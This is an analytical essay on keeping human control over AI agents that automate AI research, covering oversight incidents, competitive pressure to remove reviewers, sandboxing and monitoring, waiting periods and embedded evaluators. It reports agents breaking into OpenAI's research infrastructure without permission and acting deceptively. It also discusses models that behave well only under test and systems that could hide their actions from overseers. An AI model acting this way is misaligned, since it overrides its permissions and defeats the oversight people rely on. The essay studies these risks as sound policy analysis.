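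The distinction helps in interpreting reports of misbehaving agents. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service that runs isolated computing environments for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. In September, it disclosed six more incidents of models acting deceptively, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026).

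The agents in July had no permission to do what they did, and no check stopped them beforehand. It is harder to say whether they had goals of their own. An agent may break through a barrier just because it blocks the task the agent was given. Deception is stronger evidence of a harmful aim than a clumsy mistake is, but an agent can also deceive people to get a good grade on a single task. Neither breaking through a barrier nor deceiving people establishes that an agent has the kind of lasting objective the catastrophe argument usually assumes.

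The July incident also bears on the third step of that argument, because people did intervene, by switching off a whole service after the agents had broken in. That worked against agents whose actions people could discover and whose computers they could turn off. A system that could hide its actions for longer, or run on computers outside the company, would leave people much less time to intervene, or none.

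### The argument that competition removes checkpoints

Companies may abandon even an effective human checkpoint if it puts them at a disadvantage. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen responded to a proposal to build only "tool" AIs, which give people information and leave them to act on it. Gwern expects agents that act on their own to outcompete tool AIs because they don't have to wait for a slow and expensive person, and because they can become more capable by choosing their own experiments, data and calculations. Companies that keep people in the loop would therefore lose to companies that don't.

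The faster an agent works, the more it could have done in the time it spends waiting for a person. Suppose a person takes ten minutes to review each task, and the agent cannot continue without an answer.

| Agent's working time | Share of total time spent on review | Speed-up from skipping review |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 14% | 1.2 times |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 91% | 11 times |

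Review takes no longer than it did before, but the temptation to skip it is much greater. A company can reduce the delay by giving the agent other work while it waits for review, and more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers already run at least four agents at once at their daily peak. But someone still has to review all that work, so the company must either hire more reviewers or spend less time reviewing each task.

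If agents make research faster, the first company to automate it could build better agents sooner. This gives AI companies what Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* calls major incentives to take people out of the loop.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument beyond AI companies. They argue that governments and businesses serve people partly because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and businesses need workers and customers. If AI takes over these roles, people may keep their votes and legal rights but lose much of the bargaining power that made institutions respond to them. The economic and political effects also reinforce one another, because a state that depends on revenue from automated companies has less reason to protect the people those companies replaced.

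All of this could happen even if the AI had no bad goals and a sensible reviewer would have approved every decision. Each manager who hands over a task may have a good reason, but nobody approves the total amount of work handed over. In a minor example, several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped its sessions. That freed the team for other work, but its members presumably now hear about fewer strange failures.

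The weak point of both arguments is the assumption that checks mostly cost money. Some checks save more than they cost by catching expensive errors, and a company may also gain from a reputation for caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the second effect a "Race to the Top". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. But Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that this is a bad trade-off, because even Anthropic's safety practices are "woefully inadequate" and its rivals also copy its speed.

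### Control without reviewing each action

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI without approving its every action. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) points to methods that engineers already use for other machines. A company can give a system access only to what its task requires, install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes out of range, monitor it, and audit its work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control.

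They also dispute the economic argument, because they think a poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. A system would have to prove itself on less important decisions before a company trusted it with important ones, and a system that followed its instructions absurdly literally would fail early. Where market pressure does not discourage carelessness, they expect regulation to help, as it has in other industries.

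OpenAI's response in July fits this account quite well. It tightened the restrictions on the environments where agents run, hardened those environments against attack and expanded its monitoring, rather than asking researchers to read every command. Such limits apply to every action and, unlike human attention, don't weaken with fatigue.

But two features of AI research make it a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor. First, their argument relies on businesses noticing when AI fails, but the most worrying failure in research looks like success. A pump that gives the wrong dose harms a patient, and a trading program that misfires loses money within minutes, but if an agent overstates how safe a model is, everyone may be pleased with the result for months. Second, they expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to learn. But at Anthropic,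 the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

Limits set in advance can also have unintended effects. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities, and restricted it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59%, and the company's other models used about 85% of what was freed. The restriction seems to have worked if the aim was to contain one risky model, but it did very little to slow research.

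So reviewing each action is not essential, and it isn't possible at this volume. The main disagreement is over whether companies will build the alternatives in time and keep them when they become expensive. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist has also called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. Both count against the claim that competition always overrides safety, although the pause was a small sacrifice and OpenAI made it in response to an incident.

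### Waiting periods before internal use

In late November, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. A government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic will meanwhile try a 14-day wait of its own.

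A waiting period widens the decision window without asking anyone to read each action. It is only worth having if somebody uses the time. Suppose evaluators test a new model in 1,000 realistic sessions a day and always recognise a dangerous action. If the model takes such an action with probability *r* in each session, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

| Length of wait | Dangerous in 1 session in 10,000 | Dangerous in 1 session in 100,000 |
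|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 75% | 13% |
| 60 days | 99.8% | 45% |
| 90 days | 99.99% | 59% |

On these invented numbers, 60 days is much better than 14. But the rarer action would still occur many times at a company whose agents make a billion decisions a month, so a clean result after 90 days would not be very reassuring. Running more sessions a day would help as much as waiting longer. Neither change would help if the model behaved well only when it detected a test, or if the evaluators did not recognise the danger.

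In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how long such measures would delay powerful AI. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Both estimates are highly uncertain, and the first generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, as Amodei proposes, a company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of modest upgrades, unless the agency added them up.

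Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei calls this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Lifland's model suggests that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead even if the postponement hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

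That is an argument for binding every company by law, as Amodei wants. Lifland doubts that American law would be enough. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, and Chinese companies are not that far behind, so the United States would need an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

### Embedded outside evaluators

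The other new measure is to embed outside evaluators in the company. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR, which evaluates AI models, has already seen extensive non-public data at Anthropic, though Anthropic can redact such information from METR's reports.

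In two reports published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for most of the increase. METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spend eleven weeks at Anthropic and hold about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

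METR also disagreed with part of Anthropic's August risk report, which assessed the danger from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider who read only the public version of the risk report would have had much less information for judging this.

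The public, however, can check only some of METR's reasoning and has to take its conclusions partly on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. This may be a good reason, since publishing a faster research method would speed up the race. METR was still free to state its main conclusions and list what was missing. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

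Evaluators on this scale can check whether the monitoring works, for example by planting dangerous actions among real ones or sampling the transcripts that never reach a person. They cannot review individual actions, and that is not their job. They also have less to gain than employees from a quick approval, though an evaluator who depends on a company's continued cooperation may hesitate to offend it.

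Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight, including knowledge and causal power. Embedded evaluators have much of the necessary knowledge but almost no causal power. If METR concluded that a training run was dangerous, it could tell Anthropic and, subject to redactions, the public, but it could not stop the run.

Amodei's proposed law would let the government block dangerous training, internal use or release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this but expects disputes over judgement calls, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor. An official with a real veto would have to rely on the same evidence as everyone else, and the agents under review would have produced much of it.
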